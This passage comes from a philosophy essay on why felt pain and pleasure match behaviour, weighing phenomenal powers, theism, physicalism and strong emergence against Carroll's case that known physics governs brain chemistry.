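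Physicalists are in the same position if nobody can deduce which brain state is pain. Robinson points out that physicalism by itself is compatible with arsenic tasting delicious. A physicalist may answer that if pain is a certain brain state, it could not have been any other, so the fit was not luck. Corabi replies that the fit supports a theory only to the extent that the theory lets us expect it before we observe it. Mørch supports this with the example of someone who believes that the laws of nature and the starting point of the universe could not have been different. On that view every event was bound to happen, but it would be absurd to treat every event as evidence for the view.

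Nine is a crude count, and Corabi wanted a much finer one that matched exact kinds of injury to exact kinds of feeling. Robinson objects that this obscures the fact that needs explaining. Once an animal dislikes a poison enough to leave it alone, selection would not favour adjusting the dislike any further. So selection could lead us to expect at most a rough match, in which severe dangers generally feel worse than mild ones.

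Counting the situations in which feelings fit behaviour can also make the fit look more miraculous than it is. *Resolving the evolutionary paradox of consciousness* (Zietsch, 2024) lists thirteen, such as going hungry, looking over a cliff edge and receiving a kindness. If each could equally well have felt pleasant, unpleasant or neutral, the chance that all thirteen would match their value for survival is one in 1,594,323. But if feelings have effects, the matches are not thirteen separate accidents, because selection keeps correcting mismatches in each situation. For example, if a mutation makes rotten meat pleasant and pleasure causes pursuit, the animal eats the meat and may die of it.

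Epiphenomenalists who tie feelings to the details of each circuit do not have this advantage. But it explains only why feelings agree with one another. In the species that eats in agony, selection also corrects every mismatch, yet the resulting feelings are consistently reversed, so that eating feels bad when we would expect it to feel good. Physicalists share the advantage with strong emergentists, since they also think that feelings have effects.

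### Because of how it feels

Mørch accepts this objection to the standard versions of physicalism and interactionism, and proposes the phenomenal powers view instead. On this view, pain makes a creature try to avoid it, and pleasure makes a creature try to pursue it, simply because of how they feel. No separate law connects the feeling to the effort. Other motives can interfere, as when someone puts up with the sting of cleaning a wound, but otherwise the effort has to follow.

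Mørch's main support is a thought experiment about Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and grew up so isolated that she doesn't know what pain makes people do. After doctors cure her, she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya could tell from this single experience that anyone who feels the same thing will try to avoid it. We usually need repeated observations to learn what causes what; for example, we couldn't work out how fast heavy objects fall from what it feels like to hold one.

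Mørch claims two advantages for this explanation. The first is generality, since it has a single principle, that feelings produce their effects because of how they feel. A theory with separate laws for pain, pleasure and perhaps nausea contains as many assumptions as there are facts to explain. We don't have to assume how pain and pleasure feel, because we already know. The second advantage is that the explanation leaves no further law to explain. If a law makes pain cause avoidance, we can ask why that law holds, but if pain causes avoidance because of how it feels, we can see why by recalling what pain feels like.

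In the example with percentages, the last 10% went to the phenomenal powers view. If Mørch is right that the feelings leave only one possible combination, the view predicts the fit with certainty and keeps all of its 10%.

| View | Before considering the fit | Probability of the fit on this view | After considering the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings are inert | 45% | 1/9 | 25% |
| Feelings have effects that could have been different | 45% | 1/9 | 25% |
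| Phenomenal powers | 10% | 1 | 50% |

Strong emergence without phenomenal powers belongs in the second row, along with most forms of physicalism. The 50% figure is generous to Mørch because it is based on the assumption that the feelings allow only one combination. If we give that assumption an even chance of being true, the probability of the fit falls from 1 to 5/9, and the probability of the view falls to about 36%.

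All of this assumes that the fit between feelings and behaviour needs an explanation. Mørch doesn't think it needs one just because it is fortunate. If someone wins a lottery ten times in a row, we suspect cheating, but only because people want to win and sometimes know how to cheat. If we could rule out cheating, we would have to put the wins down to luck. She thinks the fit is different, because it would be fairly improbable by chance and has a possible explanation that doesn't involve anyone wanting it.

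She also considers an answer that some physicists and philosophers give for why the constants of nature allow life. If there are enough universes with different constants, some will allow life, and living observers can only find themselves in one of those. This answer doesn't work for feelings, because creatures that ate in agony would still be alive and conscious, and could wonder why eating hurt. If the links between feelings and brains varied randomly across universes, most conscious creatures would presumably live with some mismatch between their feelings and behaviour, so it would still be surprising that we don't.

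### Trying to avoid and avoiding

A more serious difficulty is explaining why feelings have fitting effects on the body. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, the philosophers Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett grant that it is hard to conceive of pain having radically different effects on the rest of the mind. But trying to avoid something is also part of the mind, so this does not settle how pain affects the body. They see no contradiction in a pain that puts out a candle on the other side of the world, or that makes particles in the brain swerve in ways that do not help anyone avoid the pain.

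Mørch anticipates part of this. She suggests that selection may favour creatures whose efforts tend to succeed, and that if it doesn't, we can take this success as a background assumption, since no other theory explains it either. The first suggestion fails because selection acts on behaviour whether or not the animal was trying to do it. An animal that was in agony whenever it ate, and struggled to get away from the food while its jaws kept chewing, would be as well fed as any other.

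Mørch's argument depends heavily on the remaining background assumption. If an effort to avoid something and an effort to pursue it could each equally well have led to avoidance, pursuit or neither, there are nine combinations again and her view loses its advantage. She could plausibly answer that a state with no tendency to bring something about would not count as trying to do it. But then trying is partly a matter of what the body tends to do, and it is less obvious that Maya could know what bodies tend to do just from how the nail felt.

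Strong emergentists have the greatest need to explain why a feeling leads to fitting behaviour, because they claim that feelings affect particles. A pain with new causal powers has to affect ions and membranes in a way that makes the hand reach for a cloth, and we can't infer anything about ions from how pain feels.

### Pain that people don't mind

Mørch's view would be false if some people felt pain exactly as the rest of us do but, with no competing motive, didn't try to avoid it. People with pain asymbolia, a condition that usually follows a stroke, seem at first to be an example. They report feeling pain, but it doesn't bother them and they make no effort to escape it.

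Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who argued that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and an unpleasantness. Asymbolic patients feel only the sensation. Other people have reported feeling only the unpleasantness, which they could not describe any further. If that is right, asymbolic pain feels different from ordinary pain, and Mørch can say that the unpleasantness is what makes people try to avoid pain.

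The reply is reasonable, but if "unpleasant" just means "such that we want it to stop", then it is true by definition that unpleasant feelings make us want them to stop, and this explains nothing about evolution. Mørch sees this and insists that we identify the feeling by attending to it, without mentioning its effects. That is easy enough with a burn, but much harder when someone else reports a pain that they enjoy, because the only sign that the unpleasant part is missing may be that they don't avoid the pain.

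Zietsch reports that he often bites the inside of his cheek because he likes the pain, and that he goes on liking it as the pressure increases, until he is close to damaging the tissue. Mørch explains masochism by saying that an accompanying pleasure makes the pain worth enduring. Zietsch says that he feels no second sensation, and that the pain he likes at low pressure is the same as the pain he dislikes at high pressure, only weaker. This is one person's report about his own mind, and it's hard to be sure that two sensations differ only in strength. But Mørch can't dismiss such reports too readily, because her argument also depends on what people find when they attend to their own pain.

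Zietsch also questions the story about Maya. A nail through the foot is frightening to imagine, so readers may be reacting to the injury and not to the pain. They have also felt pain with injuries all their lives, and they can't set that aside just because they are told that Maya has no such history. He suggests pressing a fingernail into the palm until it hurts slightly, then imagining the same sensation, for no apparent reason, inside an eyeball. It is barely unpleasant in the palm but would be horrible in the eyeball. Zietsch concludes that unpleasantness depends on how we interpret a sensation. Mørch could reply that the eyeball case adds fear, which is itself an unpleasant feeling.

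Pleasure may be a harder test than pain. When the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and colleagues removed nearly all the dopamine from parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved if left alone. But when sugar solution was put in their mouths, they still made the licking movements rats normally make when they taste something sweet. If those movements are a sign of pleasure, the rats felt pleasure but didn't pursue food, and a lack of dopamine doesn't look like a competing motive. Mørch could say that the movements are only a reflex, or that the rats felt drawn to the food but could not act on it.

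Zietsch's own explanation is that we learn the fit between feelings and behaviour. He thinks sensations begin with no value. Evolution has equipped a baby's brain with responses to harm, and any sensation that regularly accompanies harm comes to count as bad, much as a laboratory animal learns to avoid a red light that precedes an electric shock. This would explain why colours are mostly neutral, since no colour reliably goes with danger, and why a nervous feeling can be pleasant before a date and unpleasant before a speech. It might also explain why we hear notes as higher and lower but don't see colours on a similar scale. Pitch is a guide to the size of whatever made a sound, while the wavelength of light doesn't indicate anything so important.

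Zietsch's is the only proposal here that needs no special law to rule out the species that eats in agony, because a sensation that always accompanied food would become pleasant. But he says that an unconscious process interprets a sensation as bad, and that we call a sensation interpreted this way unpleasant. We can still ask why this process makes a burn feel awful instead of wonderful, or instead of neutral while the person still avoids it. If he answers that "awful" only means "interpreted as something to avoid", he removes the puzzle by definition, and a physicalist could do that without any theory of learning.

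### A designer, or an identity

Cutter and Crummett believe that God explains the fit. A good creator would have a reason to choose laws under which feelings make sense of what people do, whereas a universe without purpose would not tend to have such laws. They calculate that if the fit is fifty times more likely if God exists than if not, someone who started out thinking atheism ten times more likely than theism should end up thinking theism five times more likely than atheism. They consider fifty very conservative.

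They get such large numbers partly because they count many kinds of fit besides those involving pain and pleasure. When someone sees a ball, their brain prepares their hands to grasp something round, and their experience also presents something round. When someone says that red looks more like orange than like green, their experiences of those colours really are related in that way. Cutter and Crummett compare this to a machine that prints words and makes noises, and always makes a loud noise before it prints "LOUD". Learning that the noises influence the printing would not explain why the words describe the noises, because a noise could influence a printer in countless ways. Philosophers who give feelings new causal powers likewise don't explain why the feelings fit the behaviour.

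On the nine-combination count, the fit could favour God by a factor of nine at most, and someone who began at ten to one against God's existence should still think it slightly more likely that there is no God. The larger factor depends on counting possible laws that nobody knows how to weigh against each other. The fit also has features that a kind designer should have avoided. People with terminal cancer can suffer pain that is no use to them, and a creator free to choose the laws could have made us avoid fire because getting away from it felt good. Cutter and Crummett reply that theism needs only a prior probability that isn't tiny, and that evidence as strong as theirs could outweigh the evidence from suffering. Even if they are right, their argument doesn't support strong emergence. They first set it out on the assumption that physical causes fully explain behaviour, so God could have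 arranged the fit without giving feelings any power over particles.

Physicalists can reply that pain goes with avoidance because pain is the state that makes creatures avoid things. Cutter and Crummett answer that functionalists, who identify pain with a causal role, have not said in advance which role it is. They think a dualist couldn't claim to have predicted the fit just because the laws happen to link pain with avoidance, and that functionalists are making the same move. They imagine a traveller who is fairly sure that people can't move boulders, but who then finds boulders in a neat circle on an island. The traveller should probably conclude that people had been there and could move boulders after all. Likewise, they think the fit should make a functionalist doubt functionalism.

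The physicalist's better reply is that the nine combinations were never equally likely. If someone in agony found their attention wandering, felt no urge to make it stop and was happy for it to continue, much of what makes it agony would seem to be missing. If being gripped by a feeling and wanting it to end are part of how agony feels, and are things a brain does, then a state that made people seek more of it would not be agony. This is very close to Mørch's view, but she thinks the link between the feeling and the effort to end it can be known only from experience, and that the physical sciences describe nothing like it. She therefore finds some tension between her view and physicalism, though no outright contradiction.

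Cutter and Crummett answer this reply too. They imagine a mind with no body that has exactly the same experience as someone under torture. It has no behaviour and nothing to withdraw from, but its experience is just as bad, so they conclude that the badness cannot come from any connection with behaviour. Most physicalists will say that such a mind is imaginable but not possible, as they say about zombies. Whether the fit counts against physicalism therefore depends largely on the dispute about zombies.

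### What strong emergence would have to add

The fit between feelings and behaviour supports new causal powers only if something makes those powers likely to produce appropriate behaviour. Goff's pan-agentialism is one attempt to supply this. The philosopher Bradford Saad has proposed another, a basic law that each experience tends to cause whatever physical state would be the most appropriate response to it. A feeling of agony would then make avoidance more likely because avoidance is the appropriate response to agony.

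Saad's law would predict the fit, but Cutter and Crummett point out that a reversed version would predict it just as well. In that version, each brain state produces whichever experience is most appropriate to what the brain state does. An avoidance circuit would produce pain and a pursuit circuit would produce pleasure, but the feelings would have no effects. Both versions explain the fit by the principle of appropriateness, so the fit gives someone who accepts that principle no reason to prefer new causal powers to Huxley's inert feelings.

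Any such law also has to apply to the brains that actually exist. Schmid, in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, asks why the laws connecting mind and matter match the actual states of the universe, so that there is any experience at all. A law that gave pain a useful power would not help an animal if it produced pain only in an arrangement of matter that never occurs in a nervous system. Strong emergentists have to suppose that early nervous systems could evolve the right arrangement, which makes their starting assumption even more specific.

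Phenomenal powers can't be reversed the way Saad's law can, because Mørch's principle is about what feelings cause. Of the principles discussed here, hers therefore gives the fit between feelings and behaviour the best chance of counting against the view that feelings are inert. It is also more modest than Goff's view, because it does not imply that anyone has free will. For Mørch, pain is more like an ordinary cause that can overpower someone's reasons. She thinks her principle might extend to the experience of understanding something, which Goff's meaning zombies lack, but admits that this is much harder to judge.

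Mørch doesn't think her view requires a gap in physics. Dualists can accept her view, but they then face the exclusion argument. She prefers to combine it with Russellian monism, the family of views that includes Russellian panpsychism. The cook's pain could then make her careful because of how it feels, with no departure from the Core Theory.

This makes the combination problem harder, because the causal effects of the tiny experiences must add up to caution exactly when their feelings add up to pain. Nobody has explained how this could happen. The alternative is that the whole pain has a causal power of its own.

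In a thought experiment by Zietsch, a "genius mad scientist" reroutes the cook's nerves so that the brain activity behind her pain now leads her to reach for the pan. Zietsch thinks the same pain could then make her reach, but Mørch thinks this is impossible. If the Core Theory covers everything in the brain, the rerouted cook will reach for the pan, and Mørch has to say that she no longer feels the same thing, even if the part of the brain that used to produce the pain is untouched. If she does feel the same pain, then on Mørch's view the pain has a power of its own, and some particles in her brain will depart from the Core Theory in ways that work against the new wiring.

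## Could consciousness move matter without contradicting known physics?

If the cook's pain has causal powers of its own, some of the ions in her brain will move differently than the Core Theory predicts. How serious this conflict is depends on how thoroughly physicists have tested the theory and whether their results apply to brains. Sean Carroll has made the most detailed case that they do.

### What the Core Theory covers

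The theory describes the world as a set of fields. A field has a value at every point in space, just as a room has a temperature at every point, and a particle such as an electron is a small ripple in one of these fields. People and everyday objects are made of electrons, protons and neutrons, which interact through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces. Given the state of the fields at one moment, a single equation gives their state a moment later, except for the element of chance in quantum measurement. In a nerve cell, almost everything of interest involves only charged particles and the electromagnetic field.

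Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues only that this theory is complete for everyday life. It leaves out dark matter and fails near a black hole, so nobody thinks it is the final theory of everything. His argument rests on a difference from older theories. Nobody could have worked out from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail. It failed where gravity is strong, which is why Mercury's orbit does not quite match it, but it could equally have failed where gravity is very weak.

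The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means physicists apply it only to particles that exchange less than a cutoff energy. Above the cutoff there may be unknown heavy particles, or space may be grainy. Whatever is there, its influence on events far below the cutoff shrinks in proportion to some power of the ratio of their energy to the cutoff. So once physicists have confirmed the theory up to a given energy, they have good reason to trust it in untested situations below that energy.

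They measure these energies in electron volts. One electron volt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. Carroll's figures look like this:

| Event | Electron volts per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Pulling the electron off a hydrogen atom | 13.6 |
| Upper limit for chemical reactions in organisms | 10² |
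| Fusing two nuclei of heavy hydrogen | 1.8 × 10⁷ |
| Energy to which experiments have confirmed the Core Theory | 10¹¹ |

Chemistry in a brain therefore lies about a billion times below the energies at which the theory still works.

There could also be unknown light particles that interact too weakly for anyone to have noticed them. Physicists can search for these because of crossing symmetry, a feature of field theories. If a new particle can bump into an electron, a collision between an electron and its antiparticle can create the new particle. Such particles would give the Z boson, a heavy particle that colliders produce in large numbers, extra ways to decay. Measurements of its decays imply 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino-like particle, and physicists already know of three. This rules out any other light particle that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as a neutrino does, or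 more strongly. Neutrinos themselves interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits anything.

A weak new force might still add up over many particles, as gravity does. Experiments show that any such force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre is weaker than gravity. With a range of a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but still only 10⁻²⁷ times as strong as electromagnetism.

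Colliders study a few particles at a time, however, and a human brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll answers that the brain is nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. His unit of length is the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres. Confining an electron to a smaller space takes so much energy that new particles can appear. A brain has a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres, or about 10³² cubes one wavelength across, so it has fewer than one particle for every 100,000 cubes.

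This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theory fails when particles are packed closely together. But strong emergentists think a brain is special because of how its particles are organised, not how densely they are packed. A lead brick is about eleven times as dense as a brain, and nobody expects it to have new powers. Carroll concedes that existing particle experiments do not rule out laws that apply only to complex collections of particles.

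### Carroll's dilemma

In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, Carroll argues that the Core Theory makes a definite prediction for every brain, however complicated, so a theory of consciousness must either accept that prediction or change it. Physicalists, epiphenomenalists and Russellian panpsychists accept the prediction. Those who reject it have to explain which part of the theory's equation is wrong and what should replace it.

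Carroll and Parola (2024) give a more exact test of weak emergence in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*. Suppose we have a detailed theory about particles and a rougher one about people. We can let all the particles in a kitchen move for a minute according to the detailed theory, then describe the result in terms of people. Or we can describe the kitchen in terms of people first, then use the rougher theory to predict the next minute. If both routes lead to the same description, the theory about people weakly emerges from the theory about particles.

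They call the stronger kind "augmented" emergence. The large-scale theory has ingredients that the small-scale one lacks, so a single arrangement of particles may correspond to several large-scale states. For example, two cooks might have identical arrangements of particles, but only one is in pain and fetches a cloth. No theory that mentions only particles could predict which cook will fetch it.

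Goff does not need anything this strong. He can say that a given arrangement of particles always comes with the same pain, so the two cooks would feel and do the same things. He can add that the pain makes their particles move in a way that the present equation doesn't predict. A physicist could then, in principle, add a term for whole brains to the equation, but the result would still depart from the Core Theory. Carroll and Parola say that if consciousness is strongly emergent, the theory's predictions for electrons in brains must be wrong.

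Carroll assumes from the start that the world is entirely physical, and he acknowledges that if it isn't, "all bets are off." Interactionists reject that assumption, and some strong emergentists would too. His argument therefore cannot show them that physics is closed, but it does show how much of physics they would have to change.

### An electron in a nail and an electron in a brain

Strong emergence most directly threatens the principle of locality. According to the Core Theory, an electron responds only to the fields at the point where it is. In *Consciousness and Downward Causation*, a 2016 post on his blog Preposterous Universe, Carroll writes that if those fields are the same, the electron will do the same thing whether it is in a nail, a brain or interstellar space.

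The rest of the brain can still affect the electron. When a nerve cell fires a centimetre away, charged atoms move and change the electromagnetic field around them. The change spreads outwards at the speed of light, and the electron responds when the change reaches it. But the brain can affect the electron only in this way, through the value of a field at the point where the electron is.

Suppose the cook's conscious brain as a whole pushes a sodium ion to the left, and another sodium ion, in a dish of salty water, is in exactly the same fields. If the laws are local, both ions have the same chance of moving left, but if the push depends on the organisation of a whole conscious brain, their chances differ even though conditions at the two positions are identical.

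Some bacteria switch on certain genes only when many other bacteria are nearby, which biologists call quorum sensing. Carroll accepts that the best description of such a system may include an influence of the whole on its members. But a bacterium has sensors and chemical machinery that detect how crowded it is. An electron, as far as anyone knows, has no parts, so it has nothing in which to store a record of the brain around it.

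To keep the behavior of electrons local, a strong emergentist could suppose that conscious brains produce a new field and that electrons respond to it wherever they encounter it. In ordinary physics, an object's field is the sum of independent contributions from its particles. The new field, however, would have to appear when electrons, protons and neutrons form a brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. Carroll mentions this possibility and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has investigated it carefully. The usual searches for new forces would probably miss the field because they compare nonconscious lumps of different materials.

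This is a gap in the evidence, but the field would still violate locality, because whether it appeared at a given point would depend on how billions of cells are arranged across fifteen centimetres of tissue. No existing field has a source of that kind.

### Changing the masses and charges

Carroll considers several ways to write consciousness into the equation. The most direct is to let the properties of particles depend on their situation:

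mₙ → mₙ(S) and qₙ → qₙ(S).

Here mₙ and qₙ are the mass and electric charge of particles of type n, and S is a particle's whole situation, including any conscious states. S might include a measure of how conscious the brain is, such as the one in integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a certain kind of interconnectedness. The rates of all chemical reactions depend on these masses and charges, so a conscious state that changed them would change what nerve cells do.

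Carroll points out that if consciousness moved matter, it would seem to violate the conservation of energy and momentum. Physicists derive energy conservation from the fact that the laws of physics are the same at all times. If an electron's mass depends on whether the cook is in pain, the law for that electron changes when the pain begins, and the derivation no longer applies.

An electron's mass is equivalent to about 511,000 electron volts, so raising it by one per cent takes about 5,100, more than a thousand times the energy of a carbon bond. Doing this to every electron in a brain would take roughly the energy released by ninety tons of TNT, and would make a typical reaction in a cell run only about a fifth faster or slower. Making someone fetch a cloth by changing masses would therefore take an absurd amount of energy, unless the power acted on a few electrons at a time.

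Charges are easier to change, but changing them causes other problems. If electrons became one per cent more negative and protons stayed the same, the brain would no longer be electrically neutral and would fly apart. If both changed together, atoms would survive, but the standard equations for electromagnetism are consistent only if the total charge in a closed region stays constant, so letting charges vary would also require rewriting those equations.

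Known physics allows particle masses to vary. Electrons get their mass from the Higgs field, so their mass would change if the field's value did. Total energy would still be conserved, because the field would supply or absorb the difference. Carroll asks whether a "mental sector" could change masses in the same way. If it could, total energy would be conserved, but the energy of ordinary matter would not, and conscious brains would gain or lose energy that nobody could trace to food, blood or heat.

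### Changing the odds

The other way in is through chance. In quantum theory, each possible outcome a of a measurement has a number called its amplitude, written ψₐ, and the Born rule gives the probability of that outcome:

p(a) = |ψₐ|².

Suppose an ion has an amplitude of 0.6 to be found on the left of a channel and 0.8 to be found on the right. It will turn up on the left 36% of the time and on the right 64% of the time. As far as physicists know, nothing further decides which it will be. Carroll's modified rule is

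p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ),

where Mₐ is some mental quantity attached to the outcome and f is a function that nobody has yet specified. If the cook's fear of the pan raised M for the left side, the ion might turn up there half the time. Over many ions this could change whether a nerve cell fires. Experiments on unconscious equipment would continue to agree with the ordinary rule.

Chalmers thinks that if consciousness moves matter anywhere, quantum measurement is the likeliest place, and energy conservation gives one reason to agree with him. Carroll raises the problem of energy conservation only for masses and charges. If a mind changes the odds given by the Born rule, whether energy is conserved depends on the outcomes. If the ion has the same energy on both sides, favouring one side doesn't change the total energy. The total also stays the same if the left side requires 0.1 electron volts more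 and the surroundings supply it each time. The new odds change the average total energy only when the total is uncertain beforehand. For example, if an isolated system had an even chance of two total energies 0.1 electron volts apart, and a mind made the higher one come up three times in four, the system would gain 0.025 electron volts on average.

Even where energy is conserved, the modified rule would have other strange effects. A mind that always chose the side that draws heat from the surroundings could cool them without doing any work, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. It could also send messages faster than light. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles whose spins always turn out opposite, however far apart they are. Imagine that one particle from each of many pairs is in the cook's brain and the other is in a distant laboratory. If she could make hers come out "up" more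 often than not, the distant ones would come out "down" more often than not, and someone there could learn her choice immediately. This is impossible under the Born rule because nobody can influence which result they get. A defender of the modified rule would have to explain why the paired spins would no longer always be opposite, or accept that signals can travel faster than light, contrary to relativity.

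Some physicists and philosophers have proposed instead the more modest idea that consciousness causes measurement, so that a quantum state settles on one outcome when a conscious being is involved. If the Born rule still sets the odds, consciousness determines when the ion settles but not where. It could still have some influence through timing, since measuring a system very frequently can keep it from changing. But that would hold ions in place, and it's unclear how this would make a cook careful.

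Carroll also considers whether particles could have mental states that vary independently of their physical ones. An electron has two spin states, and its antiparticle has two more. If electrons could also be "happy" or "sad", calculations of how they scatter would have to count these additional states, and the results would contradict experiment. So either all electrons are in the same mental state, which makes no difference to how they move, or mental states do not obey the rules that every other property of a particle obeys.

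None of these proposals is contradictory, and Carroll doesn't say they are. He asks for the same detail physicists would expect from any other new law: what the mental quantity is, how it changes over time, and what form the function f takes. Neither Goff nor anyone else who argues for strong emergence from evolution has provided this.

### Adding to physics without changing it

In *Putting Consciousness First*, Goff replies to Carroll that he isn't changing the Core Theory. He thinks it is a complete account of what particles and fields can do by their own nature. But he also thinks brains have further capacities of their own, which work together with those of the particles to determine what happens. He describes this as a new neurobiological theory "kicking in", not as quantum field theory breaking down.

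A simple example shows the limits of this reply. A balloon rubbed on a jumper and held over a scrap of paper will lift the paper off a table. Newton's law still gives the Earth's pull on the paper correctly, and the balloon doesn't change that pull. But someone who predicted the paper's movement from gravity alone would wrongly say that it will stay on the table, because they left out the electric force.

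In the same way, the Core Theory could be right about what every electron in the cook's brain contributes, while a prediction from the theory alone is wrong about where the electrons go. So Goff can fairly say that his view doesn't contradict the theory as he understands it. But physicists also use the theory to predict what happens next from the complete state of the fields, and its equation has no term for any other influence. If Goff is right, the equation's predictions about brains are false. Whether we call that a modification of the theory or a supplement to it is mostly a choice of words.

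The example also shows that Goff's account lacks a law of combination. Physicists can predict what the paper does because they know how to combine the two forces, which they add as vectors. *On emergence from the perspective of physical science* (Moon and LaRock, 2017) discusses C. D. Broad's point that nobody can predict a whole from its parts without a law for how the parts' separate contributions combine. The law may be general, like vector addition, or it may apply only to one kind of whole, and Broad counted the second case as emergence. Goff needs a law for how the capacities of conscious brains combine with those of ions, and he accepts that strong emergentists have "serious theoretical work" to do here.

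Goff and Carroll both think that if brains have new powers, the perfect predictor will be wrong about some particles, and that experiments could reveal this. Carroll says such a finding would be the greatest discovery in physics since quantum mechanics. He thinks physics already makes new powers in brains very unlikely, but Goff thinks physicists have mostly studied what particles contribute, and that only research on brains can show whether brains contribute something too.

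Goff is right that collisions between single particles cannot settle this. Someone who studied gravity for a century by weighing uncharged balls would learn nothing about electricity. But electricity was a familiar kind of addition to physics. Charged particles produce it everywhere, in balloons and thunderclouds as well as in nerves, it acts locally, and it conserves energy. The powers Goff proposes would appear only in certain brains, or perhaps certain organisms, and would depend on how the whole is organised. Physicists have never had to add anything like that. So Carroll's case does not refute strong emergence, but it gives us strong reason to think it improbable before we look at any brains, and the evidence from evolution has to be strong enough to outweigh that.

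The neuroscientist and Nobel laureate Roger Sperry believed that conscious states control nerve cells from above but do "not disrupt or intervene" in what the cells do to one another. He compared this to a wheel rolling downhill, which carries all its molecules with it while they keep their usual relations to each other. Moon and LaRock object that the molecules and the slope are enough to explain why the wheel rolls. Consciousness would therefore be weakly emergent if it were like the wheel's rolling, and it would have to intervene in what the cells do to have any further effect.

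### Control from above

George Ellis, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, argues in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) that the particle level is not causally complete by itself in solids, computers or living things. He works out the details in a companion paper, *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020).

Ellis's clearest example is a transistor, a tiny switch in a computer chip. Whether electrons flow through it depends on the voltage at a terminal called the gate. Physicists include this voltage in the formula for the electrons' energy as a term that changes over time, and in a working computer, the program determines when it changes. If we run a different program, electrons flow in different places. He concludes that the program controls the electrons from a higher level.

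Ellis finds the same pattern in the body. A nerve cell's membrane has pores called ion channels, and the voltage across the membrane changes the shape of some of them, which lets ions through or keeps them out. In the heart, a circuit involving many parts of the pacemaker cells produces the rhythm, which in turn determines when particular channels open. According to Ellis, the particles interact as the laws of physics dictate, but the biological context determines the outcome.

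All of this is true, but it gives no new causal powers in the sense Goff needs. The voltage at the gate comes from electrons elsewhere in the chip, which are there because of other electrons, and so on back to the fingers of the person who typed the program. In Ellis's formula, the voltage is an outside influence, but it is outside only the small group of electrons the formula describes. The perfect predictor would know about all the other electrons and would never make a mistake.

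Ellis offers two further arguments that it would. One is about symmetry. The basic laws are the same everywhere in space, but a crystal is not, since its atoms sit at some points and not at others. Ellis argues that nobody can derive a crystal's uneven structure from symmetric laws by averaging over the details, and that physicists have to add information from the higher level. Physicists do work this way, but the predictor has the positions of the atoms as well as the laws, and those positions are already uneven. Similarly, a pencil balanced on its tip falls in a particular direction even though the laws governing it favour none.

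The other argument is that the future is unpredictable, because quantum events happen by chance and tiny differences can grow. Ellis cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that, after enough collisions, the path of a billiard ball would depend on the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe. But causal closure allows for chance, and a system can be impossible to predict in practice even if each of its particles follows the laws and their probabilities. Like Chalmers, Ellis defines strong emergence by whether anyone could deduce the higher-level facts, so he can call all these cases strongly emergent without proposing any departure from particle physics.

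Ellis's examples are more useful to Goff's opponents. Arctic cod survive in water cold enough to freeze their cells because they make antifreeze proteins. To explain why cod have the DNA for these proteins, we have to mention cold seas and the fish that died in them. Ellis calls this downward causation from the environment to the genes. It doesn't require any ion to leave the path predicted by physics. If natural selection can shape DNA this way, it can also shape brains so that burns hurt, as long as the pain is something the brain's particles do.

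Rizi makes the same point with a container of gas, whose walls restrict where the particles can go without breaking any law the particles obey. Rizi also argues that invoking strong emergence for consciousness steps outside scientific method, because the new causes would have no basis in the underlying parts. This goes too far, because a new power that moved ions would have measurable effects, and scientists could look for them with ordinary methods, even if they were unlikely to find any.

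### A mind for the whole universe

In *Cosmopsychism and the Laws of Physics* (2024), William Simpson, a philosopher at Durham University, takes the opposite approach. He accepts every prediction that physicists make, but he argues that mind is fundamental because physicalists like Carroll cannot explain what laws of nature are.

Simpson considers three accounts of the laws of nature. If laws govern the world, he asks why they are so precisely suited to life, and thinks the natural answer is a divine lawmaker. If laws are just the neatest summary of what happens, then they depend on minds, because human standards of neatness help determine what the laws are. If laws express the powers of things, then nature contains purpose, because he thinks powers are always directed at some result. He prefers this last account, and in his version the universe as a whole has a single power that guides every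 particle. He suggests that the universe is more like a conscious organism than a machine.

Physicalists can reasonably reply to the argument about neatness that, although humans may choose how to summarise the movements of the planets, the planets moved in the same way before humans existed. Why the laws of physics suit life is a harder question, but it concerns the whole universe, and answering it with a cosmic mind would tell us nothing specific about brains.

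Simpson uses Bohmian mechanics, the pilot-wave theory that Goff also draws on. It is a serious version of quantum theory in which the speed of each particle can depend on the positions of all the others at the same instant, however distant they are. Yet it gives the same predictions as the ordinary theory, because nobody can control the particles' exact positions well enough to exploit the connection. Strong emergentists who find locality hard to give up can take some comfort from this, but to give a brain powers of its own, they would have to change the law that guides the particles.

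Simpson doesn't try to show how consciousness could move matter. He says his view keeps causal closure and leaves the laws of physics unmodified, so people, animals and plants all behave as the Core Theory predicts. The view may give consciousness a place in the universe, but it can't explain how consciousness helped any animal to survive. Simpson also leaves open how one cosmic mind could divide into the separate minds of people and animals.

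### Slack in the laws

Strong emergentists need room for whole systems to affect their parts, and the physicist Paul Davies offers it. In *The problem of what exists*, he starts from the physicist Rolf Landauer's idea that a law of physics is no more precise than a calculation that could really be done, rather than exact to infinitely many decimal places as we usually imagine. The observable universe is finite, and on one estimate it can hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. If Landauer was right, a prediction that would need more than this has no exact answer, even in principle. Higher-level principles could then settle the outcome without overriding any law.

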